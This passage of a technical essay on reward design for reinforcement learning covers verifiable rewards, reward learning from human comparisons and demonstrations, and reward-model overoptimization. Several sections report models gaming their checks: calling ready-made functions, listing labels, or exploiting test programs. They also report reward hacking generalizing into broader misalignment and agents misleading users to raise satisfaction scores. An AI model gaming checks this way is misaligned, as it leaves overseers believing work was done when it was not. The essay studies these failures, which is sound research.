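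They also count it as a safety benefit. If an agent starts turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They concede that this does not guarantee alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

*The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, on the Alignment Forum, is the main published reply. It raises little concern about present systems, predicting that developers will train away lying and cheating through the usual cycle of finding and fixing bad behavior. It objects to the proposal for future agents in which reinforcement learning is much more central. Such agents would try to maximize the user's satisfaction, which they can raise by misleading the user as well as by helping. Grounded measurements have similar weaknesses, since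 a tutor can raise exam results by getting the questions in advance. Feedback can also correct an agent only if people notice the harm while they can still undo it.

The author now looks overconfident about present systems. The post's discussion predicted that companies would fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, yet OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 still had to warn developers against rewarding hacks.

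*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog essay, agrees that agents need to learn from what actually happened, but argues that Silver and Sutton neglect learning from other people through language. A user who says "don't wake the baby" gives the agent a goal before anything is measured.

### Written standards applied by a model

Where no program can check an answer, developers can describe what makes an answer good and have a language model score answers against that description. *Writing-Zero* (2025), an attempt to bring verifiable rewards to creative writing, includes such a rubric. An answer that follows every instruction gets 9 or 10 points. One that follows most of them gets 6 to 8, as when the user asks for three examples and gets only one. The rubric also covers usefulness, relevance and harmlessness.

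People can read and edit these bands, unlike the inside of a reward model. But the grading model's interpretation of them is learned, because its training determines whether it gives an answer with one example a 6 or an 8.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, introduced in 2022, applies the idea to harmful content. People write a list of principles instead of comparing harmful answers themselves. A language model criticizes and revises its own answers using these principles, and later judges which of two answers fits a principle better. These judgments train a reward model. DeepSeek made its helpfulness model in a similar way. An earlier DeepSeek model compared 66,000 pairs of answers under written instructions that favored helpful, relevant and concise ones. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs without a clear winner.

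Graders of this kind lack one of the main advantages of a check, because a model can learn to exploit them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which language-model judges accepted answers that contained only symbols, or only stock phrases for opening a piece of reasoning.

### Reward code written by language models

Reward code written by a language model, like the code for the button-pressing arm, runs quickly in a simulator, and an engineer can read it. But if the model revises the code using only numerical scores, it can miss that the robot is doing the task badly. Lee and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that has to push a package gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that relied on scores, produced a reward that made the robot throw the package there.

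Their own system adds a model that watches videos:

1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package and standing behind it, and writes several candidate rewards.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records what the robot does.
3. The model scores each subtask in the videos and explains what went wrong.
4. It revises the best candidate's code, and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in all.

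On four humanoid tasks, this system succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely, while rewards written by people mostly failed. But GPT-4.1 rated how closely the robots followed instructions, and the system had designed its rewards with GPT-5, another OpenAI model. The two models may miss the same faults, and the main comparison included no human ratings that could show whether they did.

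In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), language models write the features of the reward as short programs, and comparisons between outcomes set the weights. For pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The system then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown and more critical cases under a looser one, and collects a judgement of which is better.

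The team also asked a language model to write the whole reward at once. Even with an extremely detailed description of the goal, the result was often no closer to the true reward than with no description. Learning the weights from comparisons worked much better. This suggests that language models are better at listing what matters than at deciding how much each thing matters. Abbeel and Ng had the same difficulty with driving. However, the comparisons came from a known reward function or a language model, so the experiments do not show how well people can compare invented pandemics.

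### Passing the check without doing the task

A program that checks a model's work can't be swayed by flattery, but it can still accept work it should reject. *TritonRL* (2025) reports that models asked to write custom kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, sometimes called a ready-made function instead. The code passed the tests because its output was correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes tasks where a model must find the general rule behind a set of labeled examples. Trained models often just listed the label of each example.

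Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, one camp argues that training tolerates a verifier with up to 20% noise and that any hacking comes from the base model. The other argues that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, and that systematic errors can stall training or make it collapse.

The difference between random and consistent verifier errors explains part of the disagreement. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favors correct answers. But if the verifier always accepts a particular trick, the trick gets a reward of 1 every time, while a model that solves 30% of the problems without the trick averages 0.3. Training then favors the trick, provided the model tries it at least once.

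*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested how few examples of cheating it takes for reinforcement learning to amplify the behavior. The models played a number game in which they could either solve the arithmetic or exploit the program that tested their answer. When about 1% of the supervised examples showed cheating, large models cheated nearly 100% of the time within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while models that had not seen those examples did not. The cheating also carried over to other coding tests.

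GRPO's formula makes this less surprising. If a model cheats in 1% of its answers, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one cheat. If the other 15 answers in the group fail, the cheat gets a value of 3.87, more than twice what each correct answer got in the earlier example. So both camps may be right, since reinforcement learning could be making a trick more common that the base model already used occasionally.

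MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking learned in production training generalized into broader misalignment. *Wrong the Same Way* counts this result as evidence for the second camp.

One advantage of written checks is that developers can test them before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to find its faults. Typical faults in these checks include running only the tests that the model can see and accepting printed text as proof that the code works. For some of its programming problems, DeepSeek had a model generate test cases, threw out those that known correct solutions failed, and kept ones that caught known wrong solutions.

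*UI-Mate* (2026) automates the writing of checks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each check $R$ must reject the starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and accept an example of the finished state $\mathcal{E}^{*}$:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0)=0,\qquad R(\mathcal{E}^{*})=1$$

This condition is necessary but weak. If the task is to save a report under a certain name, a check that only looks for a file with that name meets the condition, but an agent can pass the check by saving an empty file. UI-Mate therefore has a second stage that stress-tests the checks against the instruction and repairs them.

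Correcting a faulty check during training requires evidence from outside the check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some of the model's answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the training updates. In one language model, the verifier reward was rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the fall. The written reward is then one more source of evidence about the goal, and the audit corrects it.

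### How many tasks have a reliable check?

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups. In *fully verifiable* tasks, such as arithmetic, the input determines the right output. *Ideally verifiable* tasks also have a right output, but determining it requires information beyond the input. *Unverifiable* tasks have no efficient check, and people may disagree about the answer even with all the information. Verifiable rewards suit the first two groups, where the reward doesn't have to average over disagreement.

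The size of each group is much harder to establish. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a language model to rate how well reinforcement learning could teach the tasks in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. Tasks that need substantial physical work score zero. The others are scored on eight dimensions, because an agent needs to be able to practice a task in simulation as well as have its results checked. Such an index can rank jobs, but it relies on a model's ratings of short task descriptions, without requiring anyone to write the checks and test whether they can be hacked.

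DeepSeek's training data shows the limits more concretely. Its 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, avoids the second limit by writing proofs in a formal language that software can check, and Silver and Sutton report that it generated a hundred million of them. But a formal language doesn't help with most scientific work, where the researcher has to come up with the options as well as choose between them.

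Checks would be useful for more tasks if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on the others. DeepSeek's results on this are discouraging. In one stage of R1's training, which used only written rewards, accuracy on AIME rose from 59% to 74%. On open-ended tests, the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Writing, the most common request among OpenAI's customers, was among the tasks that improved least in this stage.

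## Do choices and behavior determine the reward?

For writing and other tasks whose results can't be reliably checked, developers still have to infer the reward from human data. Every method assumes that the data fit only one reward, or rewards that agree where it matters. Critics reply that many rewards fit the same data, and that no amount of data can separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

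Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the assumption into a condition. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $f(R)$ the data that people with reward $R$ would produce if they never stopped, and $g(R)$ whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, usually the best policy. The data are good enough if, for every reward $R'$,

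$$f(R')=f(R^{*})\ \Rightarrow\ g(R')=g(R^{*})$$

For data to be good enough for a given purpose, any reward that fits them must lead to the same result as the true reward, $R^*$. The developer doesn't have to find $R^*$ itself, and data that are good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. The all-zero reward fails this condition because it fits any behavior and favors none.

### A different reward with the same best policy

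Other rewards fit the data and do no harm. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, called a *potential*, to each state, with 0 for states where the run ends. Then change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot starts at the door of a house and has to reach the kitchen, where the run ends. It can go through the hall, which the owner prefers, or directly across a flower bed. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for the door, 20 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen.

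| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to hall | 0 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 |
| Hall to kitchen | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Door to kitchen, across the flower bed | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| **Return through the hall** | 9 | 7 |
| **Return across the flower bed** | 5 | 3 |

The hall route is still better by 4, even though the shaped reward looks like that of someone who loves halls and hates kitchens. The robot gains 18 from the hall's potential when it enters the hall and loses the same 18, after discounting, when it leaves. Only the door's potential remains, which lowers both returns by 2.

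*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that did not have this form, and showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. If the dirt-collecting robot's points had come from a potential that measured how clean the floor was, it would have gained nothing by dumping dirt and collecting it again. The paper also proved a converse. Except for multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other change can produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

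Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, whatever its transitions, as long as the discount factor stays the same. If someone reuses the shaped rewards above with a discount factor of 0.4, the hall route scores 12 and the flower bed 3, while under the original reward the flower bed now scores 5 and the hall route 4. In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, a new discount factor changed the ranking of reward functions, which suggests that this can matter.

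### What demonstrations leave open

Demonstrations cannot reveal shaping, and they also cannot reveal how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. Skalse and colleagues prove that the second limit holds even with unlimited demonstrations from an expert who errs in the way the standard models assume.

Suppose a robot crossing a footbridge falls into the river 10% of the time on a dry day and half the time on an icy day. The table gives three rewards for the outcomes, and the average reward for crossing on each kind of day.

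| Safe crossing | Fall | Average, dry | Average, icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | 5 | −15 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 25 |

An expert who plans by averages crosses equally often under all three rewards, so no number of demonstrations from dry days can distinguish them. On an icy day, the robot stays off the bridge under the first reward, but under the third it crosses *because* it will probably fall in.

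The general theorem is just as discouraging. Wherever a new environment works differently from the old one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value. This applies to anything computable from the expert's expected returns, which covers most inverse reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the situation and the action. But a simulator with slightly inaccurate physics counts as a changed environment, and roboticists routinely train in such simulators.

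### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Comparing a clip of a safe crossing with a clip of a fall, for example, would settle the footbridge question. If people compare clips of every length, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined, but a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another.

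Whether comparisons determine the reward depends on whether people make mistakes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to Ann, and 0, 9 and 10 to Ben. They rank the outcomes identically, so if neither ever errs, they give the same answer to every comparison. Yet they should act differently when offered a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average to each of them, so Ann should take it, because the middle outcome is worth only 1 to her, and Ben should not, because it is worth 9 to him. If they err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their error rates reveal this difference in their rewards. Ann picks the worst outcome over the middle one 27% of the time, and Ben does so about once in 8,000 comparisons.

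Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the exact pattern of the noise and on infinite data. In real projects, researchers rarely ask about the same pair often enough to measure an error rate.

The theorem also needs clips of different lengths. The 2017 experiments used clips of equal length, which cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Such a constant matters if an agent can end its own run, because the agent will prolong the run if it gains a point per step and hurry to finish if it loses one. Christiano and colleagues had another reason for keeping runs from ending early, but doing so also made the constant harmless.

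So far, the critics' point is valid but limited. In a fixed environment, most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy, with error-free comparisons as the main exception. Problems arise when someone uses the learned reward in a different environment.

### The planner and the reward

All of these results rest on an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward and the *planner* $p$ is the procedure, biases included, that turns a reward into a policy. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in any situation, and only has to split it into a planner and a reward with $p(R)=\pi$.

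Any reward at all will do, given a suitable planner. The most troubling case is a simple reversal. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward whatever $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A driver who hates delays and is good at avoiding them behaves exactly like a driver who loves delays but always mistakenly picks the route with the fewest. Both make the same choice on every road, so observing more choices can't show which description is right. A machine that acted on the second description would deliberately delay people to satisfy a preference they may not have.

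The natural response is that the second description is silly, and that a preference for simple explanations should rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By that measure, the reversed pair costs only a couple of minus signs. Some absurd pairs may even be simpler than the truth:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.
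- The person gets 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do, and grabs the nearest point every time.

Both are short once the program contains $\pi$, and any correct pair has to contain $\pi$ in some form. A sensible account is longer because it also has to separate mistakes from preferences and specify how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would include what they would have paid without the bias, and their behavior doesn't contain that information.

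The reversal is hard to dispute, but the claim that the sensible account is more complex is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, and complexity measured by program length also depends on the programming language. The reversal is enough for their purpose, though, since a tie between a reward and its opposite already leaves the reward undetermined.

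Still, everyone who builds a reward-learning system assumes something about how people plan. Ng and Russell assumed perfect planning, and Ziebart assumed noisy planning. By this argument, behavior alone can never justify such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They see the result as a reason to look for a small set of good ones. I think they are right, and that the open question is how accurate a model of people has to be.

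### Assumptions about human error

Researchers usually assume that people's departures from the best option are random, but this assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose someone wants to skip dessert but orders it 30 evenings in a row. If each order were an independent slip with a 27% chance, 30 in a row would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{17}$. Researchers using a model that allows only random slips will therefore infer that this person wants dessert.

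One solution is to build the person's specific biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with biases such as shortsighted planning. This helps if the designer has listed the right biases.

Merker and colleagues model inattention instead. The standard formula uses a single number $\beta$ for how reliably a person chooses, but they give each feature of the task its own $\beta$. A value of 0 means that the person ignored that feature, so the robot need not conclude that the person doesn't care about it.

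### More environments and more kinds of feedback

Varied environments help in the footbridge example. If the expert crosses on dry days and stays home on icy ones, that behavior rules out the second and third rewards. Varied environments don't rule out the reversed planner, which matches the expert in any weather.

Another reply is to use more kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A *grounding* $\psi$ translates each option into robot behavior, so that a reward can score it:

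$$P(c^{*}\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\psi(c^{*}))]\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\psi(c))]\big)}$$

With two clips as the options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other options and groundings cover very different behavior.

| What the person does | Options | Behavior that the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every run they could have shown | The runs themselves |
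| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or leave it alone | Stopping now, or carrying on |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward they could have written | What the robot would do under each |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The histories that lead to each state |

Since every row uses the same formula, a robot can combine all the evidence by multiplying the probabilities. One kind of evidence can also provide information that another lacks. If a person compares two paths to the same goal, one of them across a rug, the answer shows what they think of the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration that ends at the goal provides the missing information about the goal.

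Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone, provided neither contains all the information in the other. They add that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so data from a new environment may narrow it down more than a new kind of feedback would.

The scheme's weak point is that the robot often has to guess which options the person had. If a driver took the free route because the toll road was closed, but the robot thinks it was open, the robot will overestimate how much the driver minds tolls. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their formula is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it assumes that people are roughly rational in everything they do.

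### People who are still finding out what they like

A fixed model of a person also goes wrong when the person is changing. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error, such as a new subscriber trying out films. The observer sees which films the subscriber chooses but not how much the subscriber enjoys them.

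Suppose first that the subscriber is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero. An observer who always guesses that the subscriber's latest choice is the best one does almost as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 larger than the subscriber's. But the observer may never learn anything else about the rewards. If the subscriber watches only thrillers, they may love thrillers and hate everything else, or they may like all films equally. No method can determine which is true, because both possibilities fit the subscriber's choices.

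A subscriber who keeps choosing noisily reveals more. If they settle into 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, the differences between the logarithms of those shares give the gaps in reward, about 0.69 between thrillers and comedies and 1.10 between comedies and documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time, as long as the subscriber's own estimates improve quickly enough. The observer must also know $\beta$. These gaps assume that $\beta$ is 1, and if it is really 2, the true gaps are half as large.

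These theorems are about model learners, not people, and the team concedes that its noisy learner leaves out the limits on human reasoning. They do sharpen the earlier point about Ann and Ben: someone who has become very good at getting what they want is a poor source of information about everything else.

There may also be no stable reward to find. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people's preferences drift, even during a long labeling session, and that the way a screen displays the options affects which one people choose. Some behavioral economists doubt that preferences exist except as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. If they are right, a reward model is a summary too, and its accuracy depends on the setting in which people answered.

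### When annotators disagree

Companies usually pool the answers of many people and fit one reward model to them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a model learns. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is answering.

A model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers.

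Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Some students need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for people with low incomes. Suppose 80% of the users who give feedback are well off, and the answers are worth the following amounts to each group.

| Answer | Well-off users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average value | Average chance of winning a comparison |
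|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

The grant has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks it last because each comparison counts equally, however much is at stake for the person making it. A model fitted to numerical scores would recover the average values only if people used the same scale. When OpenAI tried numerical scores in 2019, its labelers did not.

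Borda count can also reverse the order of two answers when a third is added. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If the data contain only X and Y, X wins with 60%. Once Z is included, X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 70% of its comparisons, so the reward model gives Y the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The majority can put X back on top by claiming to prefer Z to Y, which lowers Y's share to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

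Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something hidden affects people's judgments. When they tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the model detected the conflict, even though the data didn't show which was which. Marking down answers with a wide range also made the model much less likely to prefer the harmful answers that users obtain by *jailbreaking*, or tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

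The same caution would backfire in the admissions example, because the Pell Grant has the widest range but is the answer some students most need. The developer should instead treat the wide range as a sign that information is missing, and have the chatbot ask about income.

### Testing the reward somewhere else

Most evaluations don't test whether any of this matters in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, rank 500 runs by the learned reward and by the true one, and measure how well the rankings agree. All the runs have the same starting state, so harmless shaping doesn't lower the score. But the runs come from agents that trained on the true reward in the same environment, so they probably include little of what an agent would do if it trained on a flawed reward, and nothing of what would happen on an icy day.

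A more telling test would be to freeze the learned reward, change the environment, train a new policy there and see what it does. The change should introduce something that the rewards fitting the data score differently, such as a second toll or a slippery bridge. If the new policy behaves well, the remaining ambiguity was probably harmless. If it behaves badly, the experimenter can collect human data in the new environment and fit the reward again. If a single reward now explains both sets of data, the first set was too narrow. If no reward explains both, the model of how people choose is probably wrong, and more data of either kind won't fix it.

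Few experiments come close to training a new policy on a reward learned from people and having people judge it in a new setting. The tests with lava and with the trap in the corner changed what the agent would meet, but used programs in place of people. OpenAI's summarization policy, trained on Reddit posts, also worked on news articles when people judged the summaries, but the researchers reused that policy instead of training a new one on the old reward. A test with people would also rule out the reversed planner, though it would require one more normative assumption, that people mean it when they object to a machine that drives them in circles.

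## What happens when an agent optimizes a reward that is still being learned

An agent can go wrong on a learned reward even when its environment stays the same, because a better policy reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the agent can exploit errors in the reward model. Fresh human feedback can correct these errors, but it also lets the agent influence its own reward, because what the agent does now affects what people say later. Better data helps prevent the agent from exploiting errors, but does little to stop it from influencing the reward if it can choose where the data comes from.

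### Rewards that stopped learning

In one version of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. A program had made the comparisons using the game's score, so mistaken labels cannot explain the failure. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the clips came from an early policy. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so the model probably learned a lot about missing and little about scoring.

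Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run in each of nine Atari games, froze it after it had received all its labels, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed.

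Each of these reward models had already produced a successful agent. The new agent presumably tried things in a different order and found loopholes that the first had missed. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward behind it is good. DeepMind claimed that an advantage of reward modeling is that designers can switch to a better learning algorithm, but this result shows that the new agent may need new feedback.

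### What online feedback needs in order to work

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. When labeling continued, the annotator could mark down exploits as they became common in the clips. The researchers compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to fool it. But the annotator could correct an exploit only after the agent had begun using it. Even with continued labeling, the score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, though a temporary drop does no harm in a game.

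The exploit also has to appear in the clips that people compare. Suppose they compare 100 randomly chosen pairs, or 200 clips in total. If the exploit appears in 1% of the agent's clips, they have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one clip in 10,000, the chance is 2%. Rare exploits hardly affect an Atari score, but outside games they can do lasting damage.

The timing of human feedback also matters. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the rate of questions fell in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so people were asked fewer questions about an exploit the agent discovered late than about one it discovered early. They also suspected that contractors who worked at uneven rates had concentrated their labels on narrow parts of the game.

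The annotator must also recognize the exploit in a clip of under two seconds. In most of the Atari experiments, the annotator was a program that read the true score, so it always recognized the exploit. These experiments show that online feedback works with an annotator that is never fooled, but they do not show that it works with people.

### How far can a policy go before it gets worse?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the problem in language models at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

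They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from the original model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The gold reward followed two simple curves:

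$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

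Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The table uses made-up constants, with $a=1$ for both methods, $b=0.25$ for best-of-n and $b=0.5$ for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/2b=2$ | $e^{a/b-1}\approx2.7$ |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 7.4 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16 | 55 |

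With these constants, best-of-n gives the best answers with about 150 samples, and more samples make the answers worse. The proxy's score keeps rising past that point, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when to stop.

Random noise in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that the proxy scores 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. The true reward rises by only half the gain in proxy score, but more optimization still helps. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must fail in a different way at the extremes. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think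 failures of this kind are mainly responsible for $b$, which shrank steadily as the proxy model got larger.

Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as much data helped considerably, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the widely used KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

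These curves describe only the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. Real projects also have a gap between the labels and what people want.

### Direct methods and larger datasets

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

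Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $M$ has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. At best, the policy picks the top answer among those $2M$. With $p=1$, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million comparisons allow 5.4.

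To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies on different amounts of the data, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. Under either form, adding more data of the same kind brings severely diminishing returns.

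The theorem assumes that somebody chose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. It therefore describes the frozen case, and online feedback might do better. Gao and colleagues estimated how much better under two assumptions: that $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time developers retrain the reward model on fresh data, and that the distances covered between retrainings add up. With $k$ reward models in succession, the gold reward becomes

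$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

With the constants in the table, a policy that moves a distance of 4 on one reward model ends with a gold reward of 1.23, which is past the peak. If it instead moves a distance of 1 on each of four reward models, it ends with a gold reward of 4. The formula cannot hold for unlimited $k$, because the reward at a fixed total distance would then grow without limit. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

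### Lowering the reward where models disagree

Developers can also make the policy avoid answers that the reward model is unsure about. The usual way is to train an ensemble of reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for combining the ensemble's scores. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed scores with worse ones but pays a price for straying from them. If the scores follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the policy should train on

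$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

They set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, for simplicity. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exact version of the rule gives the lowest score in the group. The table shows the results of applying these rules to five reward models, with $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Average minus penalty | Lowest |
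|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strange, and one model objects | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Strange, and no model objects | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The penalty moves the first strange answer below the ordinary one. It doesn't lower the second, because the models all make the same mistake about it. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, but they cite experiments by Thomas Coste's group in which cautious rules reduced reward hacking, and others by Jacob Eisenstein's group in which the reward models shared some failures. They also note that five models give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 70%.

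Measuring uncertainty well is hard. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four methods, including two kinds of ensemble, on how often they were confidently right and confidently wrong about human preferences. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained to score answers. Larger models brought smaller improvements, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The study deliberately left out policy training, so the results do not show which method would prevent the most reward hacking.

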